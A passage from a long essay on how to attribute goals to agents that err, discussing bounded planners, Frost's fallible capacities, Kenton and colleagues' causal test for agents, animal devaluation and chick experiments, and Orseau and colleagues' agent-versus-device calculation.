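However, the learner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling on the wrong arm under all four lights. A rat with the resulting policy would find food in only 10% of trials, but under this measure it would count as no less focused than a rat that always went to the lit arm. If we allow zero training, the learner keeps its initial policy, which could be any policy, so every policy belongs to the set. Shimi recognised this danger and suggested a minimum amount of training, perhaps enough for the learner to update its estimate of every state, or of every action in every state, at least once.

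Commenters on his proposal found this minimum too high in some cases and too low in others. A program that had visited every position in Go would have become extremely strong, so the minimum would exclude the weak players whom Shimi wanted to include. Another commenter described someone who wants to eat sweet things and tries an unfamiliar fruit, which turns out to be bitter. A learner that had already tried everything would have left the fruit alone, so tasting it would count as a departure from the goal. The minimum may be too low for learners that revise their estimates of states they have never visited, because they may need hardly any training to revise every estimate once.

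The choice of learning algorithm also matters. If we allow every algorithm, then for any policy, some algorithm will produce that policy whenever the goal is G, without learning anything, so any policy can count as directed at G. We could allow only a simple algorithm such as SARSA, which Shimi mentions. But basic SARSA keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state, so experience of one state doesn't affect what it does in another. Most animals generalise much more. In reply to these comments, Shimi wrote that his minimum no longer convinced him and that he had no good replacement. He also wondered whether reinforcement learning was the right place to start.

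One comment came from a group of researchers who had modelled limited agents as planners. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe an agent that plans only part of the way to its goal before it acts:

1. The agent draws a random budget, which limits how many situations it can examine. Medium budgets are more likely than very small or very large ones.
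2. It searches forward from its present situation, mostly examining the situations that look most promising.
3. When it finds the goal or uses up its budget, it carries out the plan that leads to the last situation it selected.
4. When that plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it plans again.

To judge how promising a situation *s* is, the agent adds the cost of getting there to an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. If this total is *f*(*s*), the agent examines *s* next with a probability proportional to

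exp(−*f*(*s*)/γ),

where a larger γ makes the search more random. For example, suppose that the agent has to choose between two situations with totals of 10 and 11. When γ is 0.5, it picks the worse one about 12% of the time. When γ is 0.1, it does so only about once in 22,000 choices.

This procedure can lead to complete failure. In one of their tasks, an agent has to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent's estimate of the remaining distance ignores the doors. An agent with a small search budget may therefore use its only key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, and then find a second locked door. With a longer search, it would have found that it needed to collect more keys first. The agent was trying to reach the gem throughout, but it can no longer get there.

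An observer can use the model in reverse, by working out how likely the agent's steps would have been under each possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with a standard one, in which the agent calculates the value of every situation in advance and makes mistakes only by choosing somewhat randomly at each step. The table shows how often each model ranked the true goal first, given three quarters of the agent's path.

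| Task | Possible goals | Limited planner | Random choice | Random choice, with paths known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The standard model did badly in the larger tasks mostly because they had too many situations for its calculations to settle. In the last column, it could concentrate on the situations the agent was going to visit, which no real observer could do. The planner model's advantage is therefore partly that it needs less computation.

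Its accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since the same kind of planner generated the paths that contained mistakes. But the model did reasonably well with human players, identifying the goal in 79% of cases with the gems and 73% with the blocks, although only five people took part.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extends the model to slips. At each step, the agent has a small probability of doing something other than what it planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It may also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, spelling "paer" when it means to spell "pear". The researchers showed people animations of agents making these mistakes and asked them to guess each agent's goal. The model's guesses correlated closely with the average human guesses (0.87 for the gem task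 and 0.86 for the block task), though this doesn't show how often the model was right.

In one animation, the agent wastes a key on the first of two doors between it and the red gem. People immediately concluded that it wanted the red gem, even though they could see that it would never get there. The standard model lowered its probability for the red gem and raised it for the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key. The model made a similar error with the blocks. After the agent had spelled "paer", it rated "reap" a more likely goal than "pear", because "reap" was fewer moves away.

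However, Alanqary and colleagues treat slips as random, and the rat makes the same wrong turn every time. Suppose the rat has a 5% chance of slipping into one of the three wrong arms, each equally likely. It then has a 1 in 60 chance of entering arm 3 when arm 4 is lit, and a 1 in 216,000 chance of doing so three times in a row, so random slips can't plausibly explain the error. Real errors are often systematic too. Li and colleagues found 141 situations in which all 14 of the reasonably accurate fast models answered every factual question correctly and still chose wrongly, where we would expect none by chance.

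A bad estimate of distance explains the rat's behaviour better, because it produces the same error each time. If the rat always mistakes arm 3 for the way to arm 4, a limited search will always send it to arm 3. But if we can choose any estimate, we can describe any behaviour as a limited search for any goal. An agent that walks away from a gem might be looking for it with an estimate that gets the distances backwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by fixing the estimates beforehand, but their results then depend on which estimates they chose. When the agents that spelled words used a cruder estimate than the observer assumed, accuracy fell from 87% to 43%.

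We can get some independent evidence of an agent's limits by watching it pursue other goals. If the rat can't tell which corridor leads to arm 4, it should take the same wrong turn when it is thirsty and the lamp signals water. If it takes the wrong turn only when there is food to find, we may have invented the limit to save the hypothesis that it wants food.

Not every departure from the best policy comes from a limited search. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, lists three reasons why an artificial agent that intends to reach a goal may act in a way that is close to the best but not quite there:

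- Its training ended before it had learned the best policy.
- Its training included several goals, and its policy is a compromise between them.
- It trained in a model of the environment that differs slightly from the real one.

Stopping the training early is much like stopping a search early, and a faulty model of the environment is a kind of misperception. But a compromise between goals need not involve a mistake. A courier who drives slowly to save fuel arrives later than she could have, and excusing this as a miscalculation would misdescribe what she was doing. The list doesn't include slips because Cano Córdoba treats an agent as a rule that assigns an action to each state, which doesn't distinguish choosing an action from carrying it out.

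### Readiness to correct

We can also consider what an agent does after it makes a mistake. The woman in the lift sees that the button for the fourth floor has lit up, and presses the one for the third. Her second press is good evidence of where she wanted to go, whatever caused the first.

Harry Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) provides a way for a test to allow for mistakes. Frankfurt holds that a person acts when she guides her own movements, and that she can guide something without interfering with it. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver does nothing because he is happy with the car's speed and direction, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to step in if he needs to and could do so fairly effectively. On this view, the important counterfactual is whether the agent would have adjusted its course if things had started to go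 wrong, rather than whether it would have done the right thing straight away.

The biologist Daniel McShea uses a similar idea in his work on goal-directed systems. He characterises them by their *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same goal from different starting points, and their *persistence*, the tendency to return to a course towards the goal after an error or a disturbance. For example, a bacterium swimming towards food sometimes tumbles and sets off in the wrong direction. It then detects less food and soon tumbles again. Errors are compatible with this account, because we can observe the bacterium's persistence only when it strays.

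Suppose we leave the rat in the maze after it reaches the end of arm 3 and finds nothing. If it comes back out and tries arm 4, it is persisting, but if it curls up and goes to sleep, we have some reason to doubt that it was after food. This applies to misperception as well as to slips, because the rat finds the arm empty whether a lamp misled it or it took a wrong turn, and it can keep looking without knowing which happened.

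But the rat may keep making the same error, coming out of arm 3, setting off for arm 4, and taking the wrong turn again. Frankfurt's driver has to be able to step in fairly effectively, and this rat can't. The patient with a damaged cerebellum can't either, since his corrections only make his hand swing further, but he is still trying to drink. If we require only that an agent *try* to correct its errors, we need to know what it is trying to do, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

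Other errors can't be corrected. The agent in the gem maze has already used its only key, and an archer can't call back an arrow she released too early. People still recognised the agent's goal in the gem maze, so they can't have been relying on any correction it made. We can keep the test by asking what the agent would do if it could correct its error. If it would open the second door when given another key, it was probably after the red gem.

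Cano Córdoba makes a related allowance when he defines commitment to a goal. From some point on, a committed agent must pursue the goal nearly as well as it can. This requirement applies only while success is neither too unlikely nor almost certain, so the agent may give up if a mistake has left it with no real chance.

An agent may also never notice its error. A woman copies down a friend's house number as 71 instead of 17, posts a birthday card, and never learns that it went astray. She would have corrected the number if she had noticed the mistake in time. This suggests a more careful requirement. If an agent that goes wrong had registered its error while it could still reach the goal, it would have done something that it registered as a way of reaching the goal.

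Even this doesn't always hold. A man writes an angry letter to his employer, puts the wrong address on the envelope, and posts it. If he had noticed the error at the postbox, the delay would have given him time to calm down, and he would have torn the letter up. He was still trying to send it to his employer when he posted it. Noticing the error would have removed the goal, just as seeing the piano removes the student's plan to practise. Noticing an error can also create a goal. Someone who presses a lift button absent-mindedly may see it light up and only then decide where she wants to go.

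### Capacities that sometimes fail

For Frost, a mistake is something that rules out success on that occasion, so an error that an agent corrects may not be a mistake in this sense. Frost describes a pedestrian who gets halfway across a road, jumps back from a bus, and then carries on to the other side. Jumping back need not have been a mistake, because she still crossed the road in one go. It could have been one if it had taken away her chance to cross, for example by sending her back to the kerb to start again. Readiness to correct therefore helps most with errors that leave success possible, and we still need an account of errors that rule it out.

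Frost draws on Anscombe's example of a man who shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing the list. Anscombe calls this a mistake in performance. But if the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record.

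A goal is like the shopper's list, because the agent's behaviour can fail to match it. A complete description of the rat's policy is more like the detective's record. We describe the rat as going to arm 3 when arm 4 is lit because that is what it does, and if it did something else, we would change the description. Even an accurate record can't show that the rat made a mistake unless we also have something like a list to compare it with.

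Frost introduces *fallible capacities* to explain how an agent can have such a standard and still fall short of it. Most theories of abilities assume that someone exercises the ability to do something only when she actually does it. Frost thinks she can also exercise it imperfectly. For example, a baseball player catches an easy ball. The next one comes at the same height and speed, but she glances at third base, lets her glove drop a little, and fumbles the catch. It would be odd to say that she lost her ability for a second and then got it back. She used the same ability both times, but badly the second time.

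Frost distinguishes mistakes from failures in which something *prevents* an agent from exercising a capacity or *interferes* while she is exercising it.

| Source of failure | Baseball player | Rat heading for arm 4 | Does the agent exercise the capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | someone keeps her away from the ball | the keeper holds it in its cage | no |
| Interference | someone pushes her, or she hiccups | a sudden cramp throws it off course | yes, but something interrupts it |
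| Mistake | she lets her glove drop | it turns one corridor too early | yes, but badly |

Interference can come from inside the agent, as the hiccup does, so we can't identify mistakes just by asking whether the cause was internal. Frost answers that a mistake is a poor arrangement of the agent's own activity, and that we can explain how this arrangement ruled out success. A coach could tell the player to keep her glove up, but not to avoid having a heart attack. The rat makes a mistake in this sense if it misses arm 4 because it starts turning too soon.

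Michael Fara takes a different view of a similar case, in which a distraction makes a seasoned golfer miss an easy putt. He holds that the golfer keeps his ability but fails to exercise it. If a failed attempt is not an exercise of the ability, it is unclear what connects the attempt to the goal. On Frost's account, the missed putt and the successful one come from the same ability, so the same goal can explain both.

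The account applies to animals as well as people. Frost thinks that non-rational animals seem to have fallible capacities, and cites home videos of their mishaps as evidence. But Frost thinks that things without minds, such as rocks and pistons, don't make mistakes, so the rolling stone has no fallible capacity to reach the summit.

But the same behavior could be described as a capacity to reach food that sometimes fails or as a capacity to enter arms 1, 2 and 3 that always works. Frost argues that we shouldn't divide capacities arbitrarily. A hot knife doesn't have one capacity to heat butter and another to heat bread on Mondays. Likewise, we explain more by saying the rat has a single capacity to run to the lit arm than by saying it has a separate habit for each lamp.

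This is a good reason to group the rat's successes together, but it doesn't show that its failures belong with them. Frost compares a capacity to know things with a capacity "to know or merely believe". The two have the same exercises, but a false belief is a failure of the first and a perfectly good exercise of the second. Frost concludes that we can't fully describe a fallible capacity without words such as "correct" that describe how things ought to go.

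If that is right, counterfactuals about behaviour can't settle the matter by themselves. A rat with a fallible capacity to find food and a rat with a capacity "to find food or miss it" would do the same thing in all eight circumstances. Anyone who wants to explain goals without appealing to norms will see this as a weakness of the account. The philosopher Georges Rey, whom Frost quotes, asks why we should think any mental power needs a normative description. Frost replies that non-normative descriptions leave out what makes one of the two outcomes a failure. This reply explains what a mistake is, but only if we already know what the capacity is for.

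The rat also differs from the baseball player in that it has never reached arm 4. She has caught balls just like the one she fumbled, which is why Frost credits her with the ability to catch them. We could test whether the rat can reach arm 4 by starting it from another part of the maze or slowing it down at the corner. If it then gets there, it has the capacity to do so, and its usual wrong turn is a mistake. If it never gets there however we help, we should question the assumption that it can enter every arm. A correct response has to be open to the agent, so if the rat can't enter arm 4, it has no correct response to miss when the food is there.

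## Is it enough to respond differently, even if not correctly?

The conditions so far compare what an agent does with some standard, such as a correct response, a response that fits its information or the result of a limited search. Another approach uses no such standard and requires only that the agent would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rat that always takes a wrong turn on the way to arm 4 might pass this test, since it could respond to a change in the maze without responding well.

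In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for acting on what it observes, if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. By contrast, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

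This lets us investigate Larry Wright's claim that goal-directed behaviour occurs *because* it tends to bring about the goal. We can change what the behaviour tends to bring about and see whether the behaviour changes too. The change has to last, because if we move the food to arm 2 for only one trial, the rat may go there under the policy it already has. To find out whether its policy adapts, we have to change how the lamps or arms relate to the food in every trial from then on, and give the rat time to learn.

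### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues turn their definition into an experimental procedure using *causal graphs*, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows. An arrow runs from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while we hold all the others fixed. To find the arrows, we *intervene*, which means we set a variable ourselves instead of leaving it to its usual causes. If we push a barometer's needle to "storm", the weather stays the same, so no arrow runs from the needle to the weather.

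Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, its choice affects which square it ends up in, and its position affects whether it gets some cheese. The graph is therefore

choice → position → cheese.

The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

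*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 70%.

Kenton and colleagues then give each variable a *mechanism variable*, which represents the rule for how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is *p*, the mechanism for getting the cheese is *q*, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. If we pick up the mouse and put it on the left, we intervene on its position in one trial. If we change the ice permanently, we intervene on the mechanism, and the mouse can learn about the change over repeated trials.

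| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

Suppose the mouse chooses right under the conditions in the first row and left under those in the second. Its policy depends on where the cheese usually is, so we draw an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the choice's mechanism. If the mouse also chooses left in the third row, where the ice usually carries it to the opposite side, we draw an arrow from the position's mechanism to the choice's mechanism.

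These arrows don't yet show what the mouse wants. It adapts to the ice, but it might care about where it ends up or only about the cheese. Two more experiments help to decide this:

- We give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.
- We carry the mouse to the same square whatever it chooses. If it stops adapting to where the cheese is, it had been adapting because its choice made a difference.

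Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms *terminal* if the response remains when we cut off the effects of the supposed goal but disappears when we cut off the effects of the supposed decision. The variable at the start of a terminal arrow is a goal, and the variable at its end is a decision. In this example, only the arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the choice's is terminal, so the procedure gives the correct result that the mouse chooses in order to get cheese.

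### What if the mouse adapts badly?

The procedure tests whether the policy changes when the mechanisms do, so it easily allows for mistakes in single trials. The mouse misses the cheese 30% of the time even with the best policy, and this doesn't count against it. Nor does it count against our rat if the lamp occasionally misleads it.

But Kenton and colleagues need strong assumptions to prove that their procedure recovers the true graph. One is that, however we change the mechanisms, every agent chooses what maximises its expected utility in every situation. With several agents, each must respond optimally to the others. This assumption looks a lot like the strict condition applied to policies instead of actions, and the proof doesn't cover a mouse that adapts imperfectly.

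The procedure may still work for such a mouse. Kenton and colleagues say it will find a decision under weaker conditions, though it may also label some things as decisions when they are not. These conditions are that the model includes the goal or something on the way to it, that the goal matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and that we can make changes that alter the best policy in a way the agent can respond to.

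A mouse might miss some changes in where the cheese is likely to be. When the chance that the cheese is on the right falls from 90% to 40%, the mouse should switch to the left, but it doesn't notice the change. It does switch when the chance falls to 10%. The procedure draws an arrow if *any* two settings produce different policies, so this mouse still counts as making a decision about cheese.

A mouse might adapt in the wrong direction, going left when the cheese is usually on the right and right when it is usually on the left. Its policy changes just as much as a successful mouse's, so the procedure draws the same arrows. A mouse that was trying to avoid cheese would behave in the same way. We can infer from the arrows that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese, but not whether the mouse is trying to get it.

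A mouse that never learns about the ice is a bigger problem for the procedure. It adapts correctly to where the cheese is, and its only mistake is to assume that it will end up on the side it chooses. In the second extra experiment, we carry it to the same square whatever it chooses. The mouse doesn't notice that its choice no longer matters, so it keeps heading for the cheese. Because it still responds to where the cheese is, the arrow isn't terminal, and under the procedure, the mouse doesn't count as making a decision.

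This seems wrong. People press the button at a pedestrian crossing in order to cross, even if someone has disconnected it. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that an agent never switches between equally good policies, and all of a mouse's policies are equally good when its choices have no effect. Before applying the test to a real mouse, we would have to make sure it knows that its choices have no effect. That requires knowing what the mouse registers, as Bennett's condition did.

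### Does the agent adapt, or does its maker?

Suppose we alter a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. By the definition in *Discovering Agents*, the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

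Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by reinforcement. During training, the program's policy would change if its actions had different effects. Once training ends, developers usually freeze the policy, and it would adapt only if they retrained it. The training process is therefore an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't. They think this is an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

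This may be true, but then it is harder to say whose goal we have found. A plumber who chooses a rock to block a pipe would choose a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the rock together pass the test. It would be strange to conclude that the rock helps pursue a goal in any more interesting sense than it did before.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah gives a cleaner example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. Two programs play noughts and crosses. One uses the board and the rules to search for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second loses to any half-competent opponent. Shah says the first seems to be trying to win and the second doesn't. A commenter suggested that the second program's goal might lie in whatever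 produced the table. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the table's moves, but replied that this goal needn't be inside the program.

Reversing the rules changes which outcome counts as winning, and this may not be a fair test for every goal. A child who just likes making rows of three would keep making them, and we would still say she had a goal. To test her, we could keep the rules and change what each move does, for example by making every mark appear on the opposite side of the board. She would adjust her moves, but the program with the table would not.

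The first program also shows that the line between having a policy and adapting it is not always clear. Its code stays the same when the rules change. If we define its policy as a rule from boards to moves, the policy has adapted. If we define it as a rule from boards *and rules of the game* to moves, the policy is the same and only its input has changed. A table with separate entries for the reversed game would also adapt under the first definition. Kenton and colleagues similarly acknowledge that what their procedure labels a decision or a goal depends on which variables we include in the model.

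For the rat, we can distinguish adaptation within its life from adaptation outside it. If the experimenter rewires the lamps and the rat gradually changes which arm it goes to, the rat has adapted. If it never changes, but other rats bred in the new maze would have learned to run elsewhere, the adaptation belongs to the process that trains rats. The unchanging rat may still have a goal. If a drug stopped it from learning anything new, it would seem odd to say that the drug had also removed its interest in food.

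### Speed, effectiveness and range

Three of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents* later treated adaptation as a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in a post from the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, suggest measuring it in several ways:

- *Speed* is how quickly the agent adapts. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.
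- *Effectiveness* is how well it does after the change. One measure is *regret*, the difference between how well the agent does and how well it could have done.
- *Range* is which changes it adapts to. An agent is more robust if it copes with more changes in its environment, and more *retargetable* if it can adapt to more changes in its goal.

They connect speed with a distinction of Daniel Dennett's between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, another measure of degree, instead uses how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour.)

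We can calculate effectiveness for the maze with the rewired lamps, which mislead in 90% of trials. The food is now usually in the arm before the lit one, such as arm 1 when arm 2 is lit, or arm 4 when arm 1 is lit.

| Rat, after the rewiring | Finds food |
|---|---|
| Original rat, same policy as before | 30% |
| Original rat, now heads for the arm before the lit one | 67.5% |
| Cured rat, same policy as before | 10% |
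| Cured rat, now goes to the arm before the lit one | 90% |
| Cured rat, now goes to the arm *after* the lit one | 0% |

The original rat still takes its wrong turn whenever it heads for arm 4, so it never finds food when arm 1 is lit. Its regret is 22.5 percentage points, because a rat that made the best use of the lamps would find food in 90% of trials. But it has plainly adapted, and its success rate has more than doubled. On this measure, the wrong turn makes the rat's adaptation less effective but doesn't show that the rat has no goal.

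The cured rat in the last row also changed its behavior, but with disastrous results, and it would have done better to change nothing. If we require only that it respond differently, it passes the test just as the others do.

### Food that has lost its appeal

Psychologists who study animal learning have tested this idea directly. They can change what an action leads to, as with the ice. They can also keep the result the same and change how much the animal wants it, a method called *devaluation*.

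Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a different food for free. In one experiment, the rats got the two foods on separate days. In another, the foods strictly alternated within each session. The researchers then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the other half an aversion to the free food, by making them ill after they ate it. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but now it produced nothing.

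In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the rats with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had acquired an aversion, and the two aversions were about equally strong in a later test, so neither illness alone nor a stronger aversion can explain the difference. Since the lever produced no food in the main test, the rats couldn't have learned there that pressing now led to something nasty. They must have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

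This is much like the test that Sehon applies to Joan and her wine, except that the experimenters created the counterfactual situation for half the rats. It also requires only a difference in behavior, so if a rat pressed less than it otherwise would have, that counts as evidence of a goal, even if the rat didn't stop altogether.

An animal may fail to adapt because it lacks information. In one experiment, rats learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food while they were full. Hunger later made them press more only if they had eaten that food while hungry in the meantime. Apparently they had to learn that the food was worth more to them when they were hungry. Before they learned this, a test that made them hungry would have suggested that their pressing had nothing to do with how much they wanted the food.

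### Chicks that had to walk the other way

Some animals fail to adapt even when they have plenty of opportunity to learn. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. A machine tracked each chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick did, and for the other 20, half as far.

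Suppose the cup is 10 cm away and a chick takes a 2 cm step towards it. If the cup moves half as far as the chick, the gap shrinks to 9 cm, so the chick just has to walk further than usual. If the cup moves twice as far, the gap grows to 12 cm, so the chick has to walk *away* from the cup, which will then catch up with it. This is like the third row of the mouse's table, in which the mouse should set off away from the cheese.

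For half the chicks in each condition, everything they could see moved with the cup. For the others, only the cup moved, and a piece of glitter tape marked the one place in the runway where they could reach it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. Hershberger then switched off the machine and gave them ten trials with a stationary cup.

| How far the cup moved | What moved | Reached food with the machine on | Reached food with the machine off |
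|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | everything visible | 22% | 97% |
| Twice as far as the chick | only the cup | 35% | 100% |
| Half as far as the chick | everything visible | 94% | 96% |
| Half as far as the chick | only the cup | 99% | 100% |

The chicks whose cup moved twice as far mostly chased it away. Nearly all of them reached a stationary cup, so they weren't weak or indifferent to food. The chicks whose cup moved half as far did very well, so a moving cup wasn't enough by itself to confuse a chick.

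The chicks may not have been seeking food. They ran towards the cup whether or not this brought it closer, so the effect of running can't have guided them. An earlier experiment, reported in Woodruff and Starr's *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (1978), supports this reading. The researchers force-fed chicks so that they never had a chance to approach food, then paired a light with food under *omission training*, in which an animal loses the food if it makes a certain response. These chicks still approached the light and made feeding movements at it, but they didn't do this when the light was paired with sand.

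But Hershberger drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He was testing William Powers's theory that organisms carry out their intentions by reducing the difference between what they perceive and what they intend to perceive. On this view, a chick can choose what to approach, but its legs then work automatically. When the experimenter reverses the effect of walking, the correction increases the error, much as it does for the patient with a damaged cerebellum, so the chick fails because it is trying to get to the cup.

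Individual chicks also adapted more than the averages suggest. When only the cup moved, all but one chick at some point managed four successes in a row from the farthest starting place. They learned to walk to the glitter tape, turn round and eat, so their new response was correct for a while. Then they began to turn too early, and the chase started again. Hershberger describes chicks strolling away, pecking at the wall, and suddenly wheeling round to lunge at the cup.

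When everything moved, five of the ten chicks never got past the nearest starting place, and those five succeeded in only about 9% of their trials. But Chick No. 3 succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway looking at the wall above the cup, stopped when the tape was directly in front of it, and lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment, it chased the cup away like the others, but soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

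Chick No. 3's equally hungry neighbours were probably also seeking food but unable to adjust this particular means of getting it. Their failure is good evidence that they didn't choose to run towards the cup because of where running would take them, but much weaker evidence that they weren't after food. To test this, we could give them an aversion to the food and see whether they still chased the cup. If they stopped chasing it, their behaviour would depend on the food even though they couldn't reverse direction to get it.

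Hershberger also notes that a system able to reorganise itself could in principle correct for a reversal like this, so his chicks might have done better with more than ten days. A test of adaptation therefore needs a time limit, and an animal that fails within one limit might pass within a longer one.

### Changes that have nothing to do with the goal

An agent with a goal might not adapt to a change, but a system may also change its behaviour for reasons unconnected with the supposed goal. Suppose the rewired lamps hum and the rat dislikes the noise, so it stops going to the lit arm and goes to the one before it. The rat finds more food than it would have under its old policy, but it changed its policy to get away from the hum.

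A change in behaviour can also look purposeful when it is partly accidental. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995) discuss how chicks find their way round a barrier when they can see their cagemates on the other side. A chick that fails to get through might wander about and happen to reach the end of the barrier, where sounds and smells from its cagemates could guide it the rest of the way. Turning away from its cagemates would then have helped the chick reach them only by luck.

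Kenton and colleagues' second extra experiment deals with the hum. We rewire the lamps as before, but now give the rat food equally often whichever arm it enters. If it still moves away from the lit arm, it wasn't doing so for the food. The same experiment rules out some changes that involve no agent. For example, a program that predicts what people will click on changes its predictions when their habits change, because its makers fit it to past clicks. It would do this even if the predictions had no further effect, so it isn't changing them to influence people.

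The requirement that the agent respond differently therefore needs at least two additions. The behaviour must change *because* the action's effect on the goal has changed, so that the response would disappear if the agent registered that its action made no difference to the goal. The test must also depend on what the agent registers, since otherwise it would exclude the mouse that doesn't know about the ice.

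The change must also tend to be in the right direction. Suppose that π is the agent's policy before some change *e* in how its actions work, and π′ is its policy after it has had time to adapt. For most changes that call for a new policy, we could require that

P(goal | π′, *e*) > P(goal | π, *e*).

This test compares the agent with how it would have done without adapting, rather than with a perfect agent. The original rat passes when the lamps are rewired, because adapting raises its chance of finding food from 30% to 67.5%. The cured rat that switches to the arm after the lit one fails, because switching lowers its chance from 10% to 0%. If that rat adapts well to most other changes, we can treat this failure as a mistake. If every change in its behaviour makes food less likely, it may be avoiding food. We still have to choose which changes to count and how long to wait, so the earlier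 difficulty about normal conditions partly remains.

We could also look for the goal inside the system. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about their goals. The proposal covers simple physical systems, organisms and AI.

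Experiments on rats show how such an intervention might help. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) describes rats with damage to a brain region involved in taste. They learned to press levers and pull chains for food as well as other rats did. But when the experimenters devalued one food by letting the rats eat their fill of it, the damaged rats changed their behaviour less than the others did. This difference appeared only in a test where their actions no longer produced food. The damage seems to have impaired their memory of the food's new value, and the experimenters would not have discovered this impairment by watching the rats earn food.

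## Can goal-directedness be measured by degrees?

A yes-or-no test is awkward to apply to an agent that gets things right three quarters of the time. A graded measure could lower the agent's score for its mistakes without implying that it has no goal.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a reason to think of goals in this way. He holds that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In what he calls the *physical stance*, we predict a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent and predict that it will do what it should do, given what it believes and wants.

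A mistake is then a failed prediction, and an explanation can still be good if a few of its predictions fail. If we assume that the man who missed his train wanted to catch it, we will wrongly expect him to leave on time. But we will correctly expect him to walk to the station and be annoyed when he gets there, and no other assumption about him lets us predict his behavior as well.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves us to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats the room when the temperature is too low" and "it tries to keep the room at the right temperature" are about equally simple. A program that plays Go well is a much better candidate for goal-directedness. A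 mechanical description of it would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves quite well. This is still true when the program loses every game to a stronger opponent.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that links what it observes to what it does, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. If A is the probability of the observed behaviour on the assumption that the system is an agent, and D is its probability on the assumption that it is a device, then

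P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

provided that we considered the two equally likely beforehand.

The agents can make mistakes. At each step, an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise chooses at random among the remaining actions. Since we don't know ε, the calculation averages over all its possible values.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The numbers below are the negative logarithms of A and D, so a lower number means a better fit. Each difference of 1 makes the description with the lower number about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other.

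| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

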